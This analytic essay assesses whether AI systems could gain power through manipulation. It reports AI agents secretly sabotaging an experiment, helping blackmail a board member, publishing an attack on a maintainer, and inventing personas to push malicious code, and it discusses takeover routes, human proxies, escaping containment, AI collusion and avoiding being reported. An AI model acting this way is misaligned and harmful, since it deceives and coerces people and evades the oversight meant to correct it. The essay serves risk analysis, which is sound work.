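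In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of failure in models from six companies. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an AI experiment it had objected to in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. Suspicion of a test seemed to matter a great deal for Opus 4 but made little difference here, though these samples are tiny. Because the researchers were searching for failures, their rates don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

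In another run, the same model found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. This kind of blackmail doesn't require an AI with aims of its own. An AI assistant with access to the files can search thousands of documents for something damaging in minutes, a task that used to take a person days.

### Two maintainers under pressure

Open-source software depends on maintainers, often volunteers, who decide which changes to accept. In 2026, AI agents pressured at least two maintainers to accept code.

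In February, Scott Shambaugh rejected a change that an AI agent had submitted to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. The agent published a long article attacking him. He still did not accept the code, and the agent later posted an apology. Its anonymous owner then claimed not to have ordered the article or read it before it appeared. The owner's instructions had described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down, but did not tell it to attack anybody. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI.

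Lynch and colleagues call this an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. It was a poor attempt, because the agent attacked him before making any threat. Once the article was public, accepting the code would have done little to protect his reputation, so p and q were almost equal. An attack like this might have more effect on other maintainers, who now know that an agent could attack them publicly if they refuse its code.

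The second case came to light on 28 July, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual traffic during a test of models' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

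Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but the conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the situation was fictional.

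The invented supporters were manipulation, not coercion, and the maintainer had nothing to lose by refusing them. AISI nevertheless warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being alert. A tired maintainer might have approved the code, and a threat backed by a real secret would have been harder to dismiss than a few strangers' comments.

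### How often spies are coerced

Intelligence services have far more experience than any AI in getting people to betray an employer. A popular list of spies' motives is known as MICE, for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Coercion has played a smaller part in actual cases than its place on the list suggests.

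*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Most had more than one motive, so the table shows how many people had each motive as their main or only one, and how many had it at all.

| Motive | Main or only motive | Played any part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 102 | 136 |
| Divided loyalties, including ideology | 52 | 65 |
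| Disgruntlement | 27 | 59 |
| Ingratiation (pleasing a friend, partner or handler) | 19 | 40 |
| Coercion | 5 | 11 |
| Recognition or ego | 2 | 27 |
| Thrills | 2 | 25 |

Coercion was the main motive for five of these people (about 2%), all of whom began spying before 1980. Herbig explains that Communist governments later could no longer threaten Americans' relatives in Eastern Europe, and that threats to reveal that someone was gay lost much of their force as acceptance grew. Taylor and Snow (2010) also found that nearly all American traitors were motivated by money, ideology, ingratiation or disgruntlement.

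These figures understate how often coercion motivates recruited spies, because many American spies volunteered. In an earlier count, coercion was a motive for 6 of the 30 spies whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited, and for none of the 88 volunteers. An AI looking for accomplices would be recruiting them, so one in five is the more relevant rate, though most of the recruited spies had other motives.

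The records also leave out anyone who reported a blackmail attempt and never became a spy. They therefore can't show how often threats succeed.

A case Herbig describes suggests why a handler might avoid threats even when he could make them. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, passed secrets to Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman working for China. In an FBI video, Bergersen says he will go to jail if anyone finds out. Kuo could have used that against him, but he calmed Bergersen down, paid him in cash, took him on trips to Las Vegas and offered him a future partnership. Kuo also let him believe the information was going to Taiwan.

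According to a CIA study that Herbig quotes, good handlers try to "stabilize and reassure the spy" so that the spying lasts as long as possible. Robert Hanssen, an American who spied for Moscow on and off for 15 years, wrote to his handlers like an anxious lover when they didn't answer. A chatbot that replies at any hour would be well suited to giving such reassurance.

### Threats on a large scale

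Sextortion, the threat to publish someone's sexual images unless they send money or more images, is the closest thing to a blackmail industry. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records more than 75,000 reports of it in 2025. The bureau referred over 5,700 of these, all involving minors, to a child protection organisation.

The report gives losses for the 64,283 complaints in which the victim's age was known. These losses can be compared with those from romance fraud and business email compromise, two crimes that rely on deception. In business email compromise, criminals typically pose as a manager or supplier to get a company to pay them.

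| Crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sextortion (age known) | 64,283 | $44 million | $690 |
| Romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,000 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

The comparison with companies isn't quite fair, since they have more money than individuals. But romance fraud also targets individuals, and its victims lost nearly sixty times as much on average as blackmail victims. People who think they are helping someone they love may pay repeatedly, whereas a blackmailed person is trying to get away from the blackmailer.

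The sextortion average is low partly because many victims are young. Those under 20 lost about $115 each, compared with about $2,400 for those over 60. Many who complained had probably paid nothing. Some who paid never told anyone, and the FBI says that shame often keeps victims from asking for help. Money is a poor measure of the harm, since some teenage victims have killed themselves.

An AI could carry on thousands of these conversations at once, so labour would limit it far less than it limits human blackmailers. It could also fabricate images instead of obtaining real ones, although victims could more easily dismiss a threat once everyone knew that such images are often fake. The risk of being reported would limit it more than labour would. As with hired helpers, each additional person makes a report more likely, and a blackmail victim, unlike an electrician doing an ordinary job, knows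 that a crime is taking place. Reports are a bigger problem for an AI whose plan depends on staying unnoticed than for a criminal who only wants money and whom the police can't find.

### Coerced and willing accomplices

A coerced accomplice is less reliable than a willing one, and how much less depends on the job. Threats work best for a single, brief act that is easy to check, such as handing over a password or keeping quiet until the end of the week, because the victim has little time to think and the blackmailer soon knows whether they complied.

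Blackmail is less suited to work that takes months. If an AI blackmails a technician into running its computers, he can work slowly, leave faults unrepaired and blame the equipment, and the AI may be unable to tell. He also has a reason every day to end the arrangement. He might confess to his wife, find another job or see a lawyer, and any of these could make the secret useless to the AI. A well-paid technician has a reason to keep coming to work, and a devoted one might report problems that the AI hadn't noticed.

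Threats could be more useful for keeping accomplices than for recruiting them. Once Bergersen had handed over the first classified document, he couldn't go to the authorities without admitting a crime, and Kuo never had to point this out. An AI could start with paid, harmless tasks and move slowly towards illegal ones, so that the accomplice's own crimes discouraged them from leaving. This would take time, and it would fail with anyone who stopped at the first illegal request. The accomplice would also have information to trade, because prosecutors often reduce the sentences of people who help them. Kuo's sentence was cut from more than 15 years to 5, partly because he helped convict another of his sources.

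## Would human-level manipulation be enough to extend an AI's reach?

Cult founders, employers and spy handlers recruit helpers through devotion, pay and threats without superhuman skill, so an AI that manipulated people only as well as a capable human might still get a lot done outside its own computers. Some writers think it could even gain control of a state. Their argument depends less on how persuasive the AI is than on whom it helps, how many copies of it are running and who already trusts it.

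### Backing people who want power

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over states with human abilities, and that a capable AI could do the same through a human proxy, someone who seeks power with its help. The AI wouldn't have to pick the right person at the start, because it could help many people a little and then put more effort into those who made progress. The paper grew out of a debate between its author and a friend who believes in an "efficient market for power". The friend argued that society notices new tricks for gaining power and pushes back against them, much as traders in an efficient stock market have already taken the easy profits.

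Dictators could order enormous projects even though other people limited what they could do. Stalin, for instance, had an atomic bomb built. A ruler with that much power could presumably build whatever data centres and power stations an AI needed.

Less famous people have also taken over states. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups could use AI to seize power, puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at over 200. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, if the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But the plotters already had power as military officers or other members of an elite. An AI would first have to win over people like them. Even they rarely attempt a coup in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

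The argument from famous dictators is also based only on people who succeeded. Many ambitious and ruthless people never gained power, and Lenin himself failed for years until a war gave him his chance. The essay's reply is that ambition must have helped as well as luck, because most dictators had an explicit desire for power that is rare in the population. Lenin and Hitler, for example, wrote about their plans years before carrying them out.

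That is probably true, but it doesn't make success likely. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million adults have this kind of ambition, and half of all dictators come from among them. If the country gets one dictator in a generation, each of the 5,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that person, while every other adult has a chance of about 1 in 100 million. The ambition multiplies a person's chance by about 10,000, yet an AI that backed 100 of these people would have only a 1% chance of backing the future dictator, unless its help greatly improved their odds.

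An AI could start with thousands of proxies, since it can easily draft speeches and give advice. It would then need time for an opportunity to arise. Lenin could wait two decades, but companies replace their models much sooner. GPT-4o lasted less than two years in ChatGPT, despite its devoted users.

A proxy who succeeds may also stop listening to the AI. In January 1933 the conservative politician Franz von Papen helped make Hitler chancellor of Germany, believing that he and his allies could control Hitler. Papen was out of the government within about eighteen months. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that AI surveillance would help future dictators keep their subordinates obedient, but this doesn't explain how the AI would keep the dictator obedient. The AI's best hold over a ruler would be to run the surveillance itself, so that the ruler depended on it.

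Proxies are more useful when they already want what their backer wants. In 1917 the German government helped Lenin travel home from exile in Switzerland, hoping that he would weaken Russia's war effort. He seized power that autumn and took Russia out of the war the following March, although Germany never controlled him. An AI could likewise back a politician who already wanted more data centres and fewer rules for AI companies, without having to reveal its own aims.

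### Many copies of an ordinary persuader

Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes assumes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do, and no more, so it doesn't require exceptional political skill. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the company that trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) is an interview with him about the same idea, that AIs no smarter than humans might be able to take over.

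People could still switch off the servers if the copies caused trouble. Karnofsky answers that the copies could recruit human allies through deception, threats or a genuine promise to treat them well later. These allies would rent property and servers where the AI could run safely. People would own everything on paper, so the authorities might find it hard to spot the danger. The copies could then earn money, recruit more allies and develop weapons.

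Multiplying the number of copies by what one human recruiter can do gives an estimate that is far too high. The Unification Church's missionary in America won five committed converts in her first two years. At that rate, 3 million copies (about 1% of the total) would win 15 million converts in two years. But the copies would compete for the same lonely people, and people would hear about the recruiting. The copies would also be very similar, so what people learned about one would make them suspicious of the rest.

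Running many copies helps an AI most when almost anyone could do what it needs, such as renting a building. It helps much less when one particular person has to agree, because a hundred copies writing to the same bank manager would mostly make her suspicious.

### The politician's adviser

An AI that already has someone's trust doesn't need great skill or large numbers to manipulate them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI in government, describes a hypothetical AI that wants a busy politician to believe a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. She has good reason to listen to the AI, because she once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

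Over a month, the evidence against the adviser builds up. The chief of staff mentions that he has hardly been at work. An AI fabricates a think tank report that his foreign policy advice has often been wrong. She gets emails from voters, some of them fake, demanding action on an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for arguments in his favour, it gives her the weakest it can find. She sees half a dozen sources that agree, and doesn't notice that they all go back to the same AI.

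The essay assumes an AI that is better than people at every kind of remote work, but manipulating a politician by controlling what they read doesn't require superhuman skill. A human aide with that control could attempt it, as courtiers have long done. The AI has an advantage over a human aide because it may also control what the chief of staff and the think tank read.

The manipulation would also be hard to catch. Suppose the AI gives the politician 500 pieces of advice a year and distorts five of them. If she carefully checks one piece in 50, chosen at random, she has only about a 10% chance of checking any of the distorted ones.

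The farming study described earlier supports part of this story, since the analysts usually followed their agent without suspecting it. But they mostly had no prior opinion and lost little by agreeing. The politician, by contrast, has known her adviser for years, and he has good reason to fight back. An AI could much more easily influence which of two obscure regulations she supports, and that might be enough for its purposes.

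According to the essay, people often go on believing a lie even when those it harms speak up. Its example is tobacco executives, who claimed for years that smoking was safe. The example is weaker than it looks, because the executives had a financial reason to say so, whereas the politician would lose a good adviser by believing the lie. The essay also argues, more convincingly, that an AI that filters her reading can keep the adviser's side of the story from her.

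A second AI could expose the lie if someone had set it up to check the first. But the two might collude, or their disagreement might leave the politician unsure which to believe. The essay predicts that people who stop trusting AI will lose out to those who trust it, because the advice is usually so good. It suggests keeping a government's AI systems from sharing a large memory, which would make it harder for them to coordinate a lie across departments.

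Governments are already adopting these systems. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Forethought describes a scenario in which most of a country's officers rely on the same AI for strategic advice. Plotters hack the AI, and it tells all the officers at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often work because people believe resistance is pointless, so a single false message from a shared adviser could help the plotters more than a brilliant argument to any one general.

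*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the most obvious people to persuade. They tend to expect AI to turn out well and are probably biased towards something they helped create. A company head who trusted an AI completely could give it access to almost a billion users and to software that runs nearly everywhere. The essay's evidence is thin, since it relies on impressions of the executives' characters. A fully persuaded executive would still need engineers and security staff to carry out unusual orders, and any of them could ask questions or tell the press.

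### Talking an AI out of its box

In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to test whether words alone could free an AI. Others had argued that developers could safely keep a dangerous AI on a sealed computer, where it could communicate only with them. They couldn't imagine anything it might say that would make them let it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a text chat while one of these sceptics played the gatekeeper. He would pay the gatekeeper $10 if they hadn't released him by the end.

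The two players had to talk for at least two hours. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules for anyone who wanted to try it.

- The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, though anything is allowed inside the story.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking them into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason, or for none, but has to keep paying attention to the conversation.
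- The AI player decides the result of any test inside the story. If the AI hands over a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper can't claim that it killed the patients.
- Neither player may reveal what happened, apart from the result, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky won against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake in the second game. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three later games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He has never published what he said. His only hint is that there was no clever trick and he "did it the hard way".

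Other people have had similar results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper, and thinks escape is far easier than most people assume. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is by a sceptic who let the AI out.

These games show that a determined person can sometimes talk someone out of a firm resolution in a couple of hours using only text, but they don't show how often this happens. Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. People who win as the AI may also be more likely to write about it than people who lose. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

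The secrecy makes the results hard to interpret, since nobody else can judge whether the same words would have worked on someone guarding a real system. *Levels of superpersuasion* points out that the gatekeepers knew they were talking to Yudkowsky, not a dangerous AI, so letting him out would cost them a few dollars and harm nobody. He won only one of the three games with larger stakes. But the game also made things harder for the AI than they might be in reality, because it had only one evening and couldn't pay a bribe or approach someone else, such as a janitor.

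*Levels of superpersuasion* treats prisons as a better test, because prisoners generally can't talk their way out even though security is imperfect. The essay gives no figures, and some prisoners do get help from staff. In 2015, two murderers escaped from a New York State prison after one of them charmed Joyce Mitchell, who supervised the prison's tailor shop, into smuggling in tools. She was supposed to pick the men up in her car but lost her nerve. Within about three weeks, police had killed one and recaptured the other.

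So a prisoner with no unusual gifts could win over an insider, but that wasn't enough. Prisons stay secure even though some guards can be persuaded, because an escape usually requires several doors to open and several people to look away. Yudkowsky suggested a version of his game in which the AI would have to convince a committee of gatekeepers, but said he didn't have time for anything so complicated.

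Companies also connect their AI systems to the internet and give them email accounts rather than keeping them isolated. An AI with this access has less need to talk anyone into letting it out, and depends more on people not noticing what it is doing.

### Do rivals adapt?

The friend's argument about an efficient market for power is most convincing against an AI with human-level skill, because its rivals have the same skill. Politicians and advertisers have always tried to persuade people, and people have learned to ignore much of what they say. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a possible future in which this continues, with much better advertisements soon meeting "much better immune responses" and brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defence lawyers.

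Cheap persuasion could also give more influence to people who now have little. Import AI quotes a suggestion that it could help small charities, grassroots activists and people without a lawyer compete with richer opponents. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects that more people would then compete for influence and power, spreading power more evenly.

Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't protect people if the AI systems on all sides cooperate against them. This depends on whether AIs would collude, and we can't infer that from how persuasive they are. If they don't collude, rivals with similar systems would be a real obstacle.

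*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers that the market for power has broken down during crises, when revolutions have succeeded. AI could cause such a crisis by putting many people out of work. This is a good reason to expect some opportunities over several decades, but an AI couldn't count on one arising before its developer replaced it.

Grace also doubts that individual intelligence brings much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean by drawing on a whole society's accumulated work. To draw on that work, an AI would need things that people can refuse to give it, such as money, legal rights and trust. *Levels of superpersuasion* makes the related point that persuasion often involves an exchange. A car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car, and an employer can offer a salary,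 but an AI starts with neither.

An AI has good advice to offer, and many people already rely on it. Grace also accepts a version of this danger. In another future she describes, AI systems have no property and few rights, but people might still give them power because the AIs claim so movingly to be an oppressed minority. The main protection is that everyone understands what the AIs want.

### What would an AI gain from ruling people?

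A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what a persuasive AI would do with power if it still needed people to run the economy. It would have to keep miners and electricians alive and working, so its rule might look much like that of a company head who imposed a set of values on everyone.

Another commenter replies that the AI would convince everyone that researchers had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. It would then speed up the deployment of robots that could run the economy, and take over once the robots were running it. An AI that ruled people would also immediately be able to keep its developer from switching it off.

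How well this would work depends on how long the AI has to wait. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that people discover its aims and stop it. If robots can replace human labour in ten years, which Cotra thinks is possible, the AI has about a 60% chance of lasting that long. If it takes fifty years, Lee's median estimate, the chance is about 8%. Skill at manipulation might lower the annual risk, but the speed of progress in robotics would matter at least as much.

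### How many recruits before the first report?

An AI that looks for accomplices takes a risk every time it approaches someone. Suppose that each approach wins a recruit with probability p, leads to a report with probability q, and otherwise has no effect. Approaches with no effect can be ignored. Each of the others produces a recruit with probability p/(p + q), so the expected number of recruits before the first report is

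p / q

If 1 in 1,000 of the people an AI approaches agrees to help and 1 in 100 reports it, the AI will recruit an average of 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 people before the first report. The first report will therefore probably come before the AI has recruited anybody. But a report does no damage unless someone acts on it. If the authorities act on only 1 report in 100, only 1 approach in 10,000 leads to action, and the AI will recruit an average of 10 people before anyone tries to stop it.

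For a plan that needs four accomplices, the chance of recruiting all of them in time is (p/(p + q))⁴. The table shows this chance when 1 person in 100 makes a report.

| Chance of winning a recruit | Reports acted on | Expected recruits | Chance of getting four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 0.1 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | All | 0.3 | 1 in 350 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 6% |
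| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 68% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 30 | 88% |

In the formula, multiplying p by a hundred has the same effect as dividing q by a hundred, but q can probably vary much more. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude was about three times as effective as professional canvassers. If an AI that is better than professionals typically triples their chance of success, that gain matters much less than whether anyone follows up reports. Japanese police were slow to follow up complaints about Aum Shinrikyo, but AISI looked into unusual traffic during its own tests and found what its agents had done.

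Skill can also make reports less likely. A good manipulator picks people who won't go to the police and begins with favours that seem harmless. Cutting reports to a tenth this way helps as much as becoming ten times better at winning people over. An AI looking for accomplices might therefore gain more from learning to avoid suspicion than from learning to argue.

The consequences of reporting an AI depend on where it is running. If it runs on its developer's servers, one serious investigation could uncover the records of all its conversations. An AI that had spread to rented computers around the world might lose only one account after a report. If people had to act on ten reports to stop it, rather than one, its expected number of recruits would be ten times as high. Combining reports from AI companies, banks and the police could therefore protect society more than a modest increase in people's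 resistance to persuasion.

### What human-level skill could get an AI

Hiring people for ordinary jobs is the easiest way for an AI to extend its reach, because it requires very little manipulation. If half of the electricians it contacts take a job and 1 in 1,000 reports something odd, it can expect 500 helpers before the first report. This approach stops working when the job looks illegal or strange.

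Human-level skill at manipulation is also enough to get money, as the losses from romance fraud show. But an AI would probably need at least one helper to hold the money for it. Grace notes that even an AI's earnings from honest work would probably go to its owner.

Insiders are harder to recruit. Human handlers have persuaded officials to betray their employers, but they choose their targets carefully, often spend a long time on each, and risk being reported every time they approach someone. An AI with human-level skill could probably recruit a few people this way over several years if nobody was looking for it. It would do better as a trusted assistant inside an organisation, where it could get a colleague to approve one reasonable-looking decision without having to recruit them.

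Human-level manipulation alone is unlikely to win an AI control of a state. Hundreds of coups show that human skill can be enough, but the plotters usually already had soldiers or high office. An AI would have to rely on proxies, who might abandon it once they were in power. It could more plausibly influence a government's policies by advising many of its officials. If a government also let AI systems run much of its army and civil service, an AI might need to persuade very few people in order to take control.

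## How far above the best humans could the skill go?

An AI with human-level skill could probably hire helpers, get money and win over an occasional insider. Greater skill would matter most for things human manipulators rarely manage, such as winning over one particular official within a week. An AI could do far better at these if humans usually fail because they lack time, memory and practice, but it would meet much the same resistance if they fail because people are hard to influence.

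The essay that compared a persuasive AI to a chess program with half its pieces ranks four levels of skill, starting with that of the best humans.

- Charismatic leader: the AI is as persuasive as anyone in history and can get a person to devote their life to a cause.
- Mass persuasion: it has the same skill, but fits it to each individual and applies it to a great many people at once.
- Hypnotic influence: it can get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible.
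- Arbitrary control: it can use a sound or a sentence to make someone do anything their body is capable of.

The essayist would be surprised if anything beyond mass persuasion turned out to be possible.

### Charismatic leaders

A few people have had this much influence over others, so it is possible. The essayist thinks an AI might gain a leader's influence without any special gift for persuasion, by running a company or a government much better than people can.

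Famous leaders may not have owed their influence to a skill an AI could copy. Rasputin had influence over the Russian imperial couple because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and noblemen who were immune to his charm murdered him in 1916. Steve Jobs was famous for making people believe in his products, but he had little influence over anything else. If some people had a general gift for winning followers, we would expect them to succeed repeatedly in different settings, but most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice.

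Lyndon Johnson is a partial exception. According to his biographer Robert Caro, he came to dominate student politics at his college, then a club of congressional aides, and then the US Senate. But as president, he couldn't maintain public support for the Vietnam War. He was at his best with people he could study and talk to one at a time, which no human can do with a whole country.

### The same skill applied to millions

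A politician at a rally has to say the same words to everyone, but an AI could talk privately with each voter for fifteen minutes and bring up only the opinions that voter shares. If it won over many of someone's friends, those friends would help persuade them. Religious texts and manifestos have changed many lives without being tailored to the reader, so tailored writing might have a greater effect.

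This level assumes that the AI can reach all these people, which has been the main obstacle for campaigns. It also assumes that people differ enough for tailoring messages to each person to help. The essayist doubts that distinguishing more than about a hundred types of person would add much, and the small gains from personalisation in the British experiments support that doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages vary far more in how often people see them than in how persuasive they are, so exposure may matter more than skill in mass persuasion.

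Religions have had centuries to find messages that convert people, but *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* attributes most of their growth to high birth rates, conquest and adoption by rulers. It argues that adults are hard to convert because they already hold beliefs that resist replacement. Telling each person what they want to hear is also risky when those people know each other. If an AI promises a farmer that a candidate will block a wind farm and promises his neighbour that she will build it, the two can discover the contradiction by talking to each other.

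### Hypnotic influence

People sometimes do things that nobody who knew them would have predicted. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. In the first experiment, 26 of the 40 volunteers went to the highest setting. In about 70 incidents in the United States up to 2004, a phone caller posing as a police officer persuaded managers of restaurants and shops to strip-search employees or customers. If criminals can find such methods by trial and error, an AI with far more data might find others.

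But these cases depended heavily on the situation. When Milgram's experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about one volunteer in five obeyed to the end. The phone caller posed as a police officer, and nobody knows how many managers hung up on him. An AI could also imitate a police officer's voice, but that would be ordinary fraud, which people can learn to recognise.

Hypnosis is poor evidence that a stronger power to manipulate people is possible. It works best on suggestible people who are willing to go along with it, and the usual view is that a hypnotist can't make them do anything at all. In a 1965 experiment, Martin Orne and Frederick Evans told six hypnotised people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare hands, and throw the acid at an assistant. Five of the six tried to do all three, but so did all six people in another group who were only pretending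 to be hypnotised. Participants later said they had trusted the researchers to keep everyone safe.

People will do extraordinary things for someone they trust or take for a legitimate authority, with or without hypnosis. An AI might get very good at creating that trust or appearance of authority. That would make it a better swindler, but it wouldn't require any principle of the mind that humans have missed.

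### Control of arbitrary behaviour

For anything your body can do, some state of your brain must be able to make you do it. The argument for arbitrary control is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out that state and bring it about through what you see and hear. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by making certain neurons sensitive to light and then shining light on the brain, but that required surgery and genetic changes.

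Ordinary pictures and sounds can have drastic effects on a few people. In December 1997, a flashing scene in the cartoon *Pokémon* sent nearly 700 Japanese viewers, mostly children, to hospital, many with seizures or similar symptoms. But a seizure is a breakdown of normal brain activity. Making someone cross a room and press a button would require a precise sequence of movements, which is much harder to cause from outside.

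Image-recognition programs have a weakness closer to what arbitrary control would require. Researchers can make a program confidently call a dog a cat by changing each pixel of a photograph so slightly that a person notices no difference. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested whether such changes also affect people.

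In three of their experiments, each with about 390 people, participants saw two copies of the same picture, altered in different ways. They chose the copy that looked more like, for example, a cat, with no time limit. On a scale from 0 to 255, no pixel changed by more than 16 steps, and in the subtlest versions by no more than 2. Someone unaffected by the changes would pick the copy altered towards "cat" half the time. Participants picked it about 54% of the time in one experiment and 56% in the other two. Larger changes had larger effects.

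The researchers designed these changes using only image-recognition programs, without measuring anyone's brain. An AI looking for ways to control people would likewise have to search on a model first and hope that what it found also worked on humans. These changes did work on humans, but the effect was much smaller. The same kind of change that completely reverses a program's answer shifted people's choices by only a few percentage points, and only when neither answer conflicted with what the picture showed. Veerabadran and colleagues note that under ordinary viewing conditions people go by the main content of an image.

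An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, examined cruder images that fool programs. It found that people agreed with the programs only weakly, and seemed to do so by making educated guesses from features such as colour. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance. The 2023 experiments are harder to explain as guessing, because the two pictures were nearly identical. Google DeepMind (2024), whose researchers worked on those experiments, accepts that the influence of such images on people needs further study.

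There are three more general objections to arbitrary control. The first is that a conversation carries very little information compared with the brain it is supposed to control. In the British experiments, the AI wrote about 1,800 words per conversation, which is a few kilobytes, while a human brain has about 100 trillion connections. The AI also learns very little about that brain from a few typed replies. However, you don't need to know much about a system to influence it in a way it is built to respond to. An officer can move a thousand soldiers with one sentence because they already know how to march. The limited information is therefore a much stronger argument against detailed control than against strong influence.

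People's brains also differ, so a trick that works on one person might fail on the next, just as an attack on one operating system usually fails on another. Some effects, such as optical illusions, work on nearly everyone, but seeing two equal lines as different doesn't make anyone act against their interests.

The last objection is that brains may be chaotic, like the weather, so tiny unknown differences soon ruin any prediction. This would prevent an AI from using a single message to determine what a person does hours later. It is less of a problem in a conversation, where the AI can adjust to each reply without having predicted it. Together, these objections make arbitrary control very unlikely, but they leave plenty of room for an AI to be better than any human at getting people to do things they could be talked into.

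### How close are humans to the limit?

Most people spend very little of their lives practising persuasion, and even professionals have limits that software doesn't. *Artificial Influence* notes that people get tired and lose patience during long conversations, such as police interrogations, and that they worry about their reputation. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise has only a few minutes at each appointment. An AI with the same message could check in as often as works best and adjust what it says based on more patients than any doctor will ever see.

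These advantages will only help much if greater skill makes persuasion much more successful. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence can't beat a careful ten-year-old, who can always force a draw. In chess, the best players beat average ones nearly every time, and computers are far better than the best human players. Some sceptics think persuasion is closer to noughts and crosses, because it takes place in a noisy social world without clear rules, and salespeople's success may depend more on finding the right customers and making many attempts than on what they say.

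The contests with human persuaders can help test this. Pooling the human groups, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuaders' true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.7 pp within a group. With that spread, someone better than 97% of their group would beat its average by about 1.4 pp. The spread varied by group, however. It was too small to detect among the elite debaters, while the researchers' other figures imply about 2 pp among the tournament winners, which would put someone at the same rank about 4 pp above average. Either way, the best persuaders in these contests led average ones by only a few points, a much smaller gap than in chess. A short text chat with a stranger may have given them no chance to show their talent.

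The AI was still much more persuasive than any of the human groups. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. So the humans had not reached the limit of what was possible, although the AI outperformed them mainly by writing more.

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives an evolutionary reason to expect a low ceiling. Persuading others has long helped people survive and have children, so evolution has presumably made us good at it already. Mathematics had no such importance, which may be why machines can more easily surpass us there. Evolutionary pressure doesn't always imply a low ceiling, since evolution also optimised running and cars are much faster than people. Unlike a car's speed, though, a persuader's success depends on the listener, and evolution has presumably made listeners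 better at resisting persuasion.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, people would have evolved to stop listening. In his view, we can safely be open because we also check what we hear against what we already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means us well. He calls this "open vigilance". He thinks that most attempts at mass persuasion, including most propaganda and advertising, largely fail, and that people who are tired or distracted tend to reject messages that conflict with their beliefs. Only 21 of several thousand American prisoners refused to go home after the Korean War, which popularized the word "brainwashing", the standard counterexample to his view.

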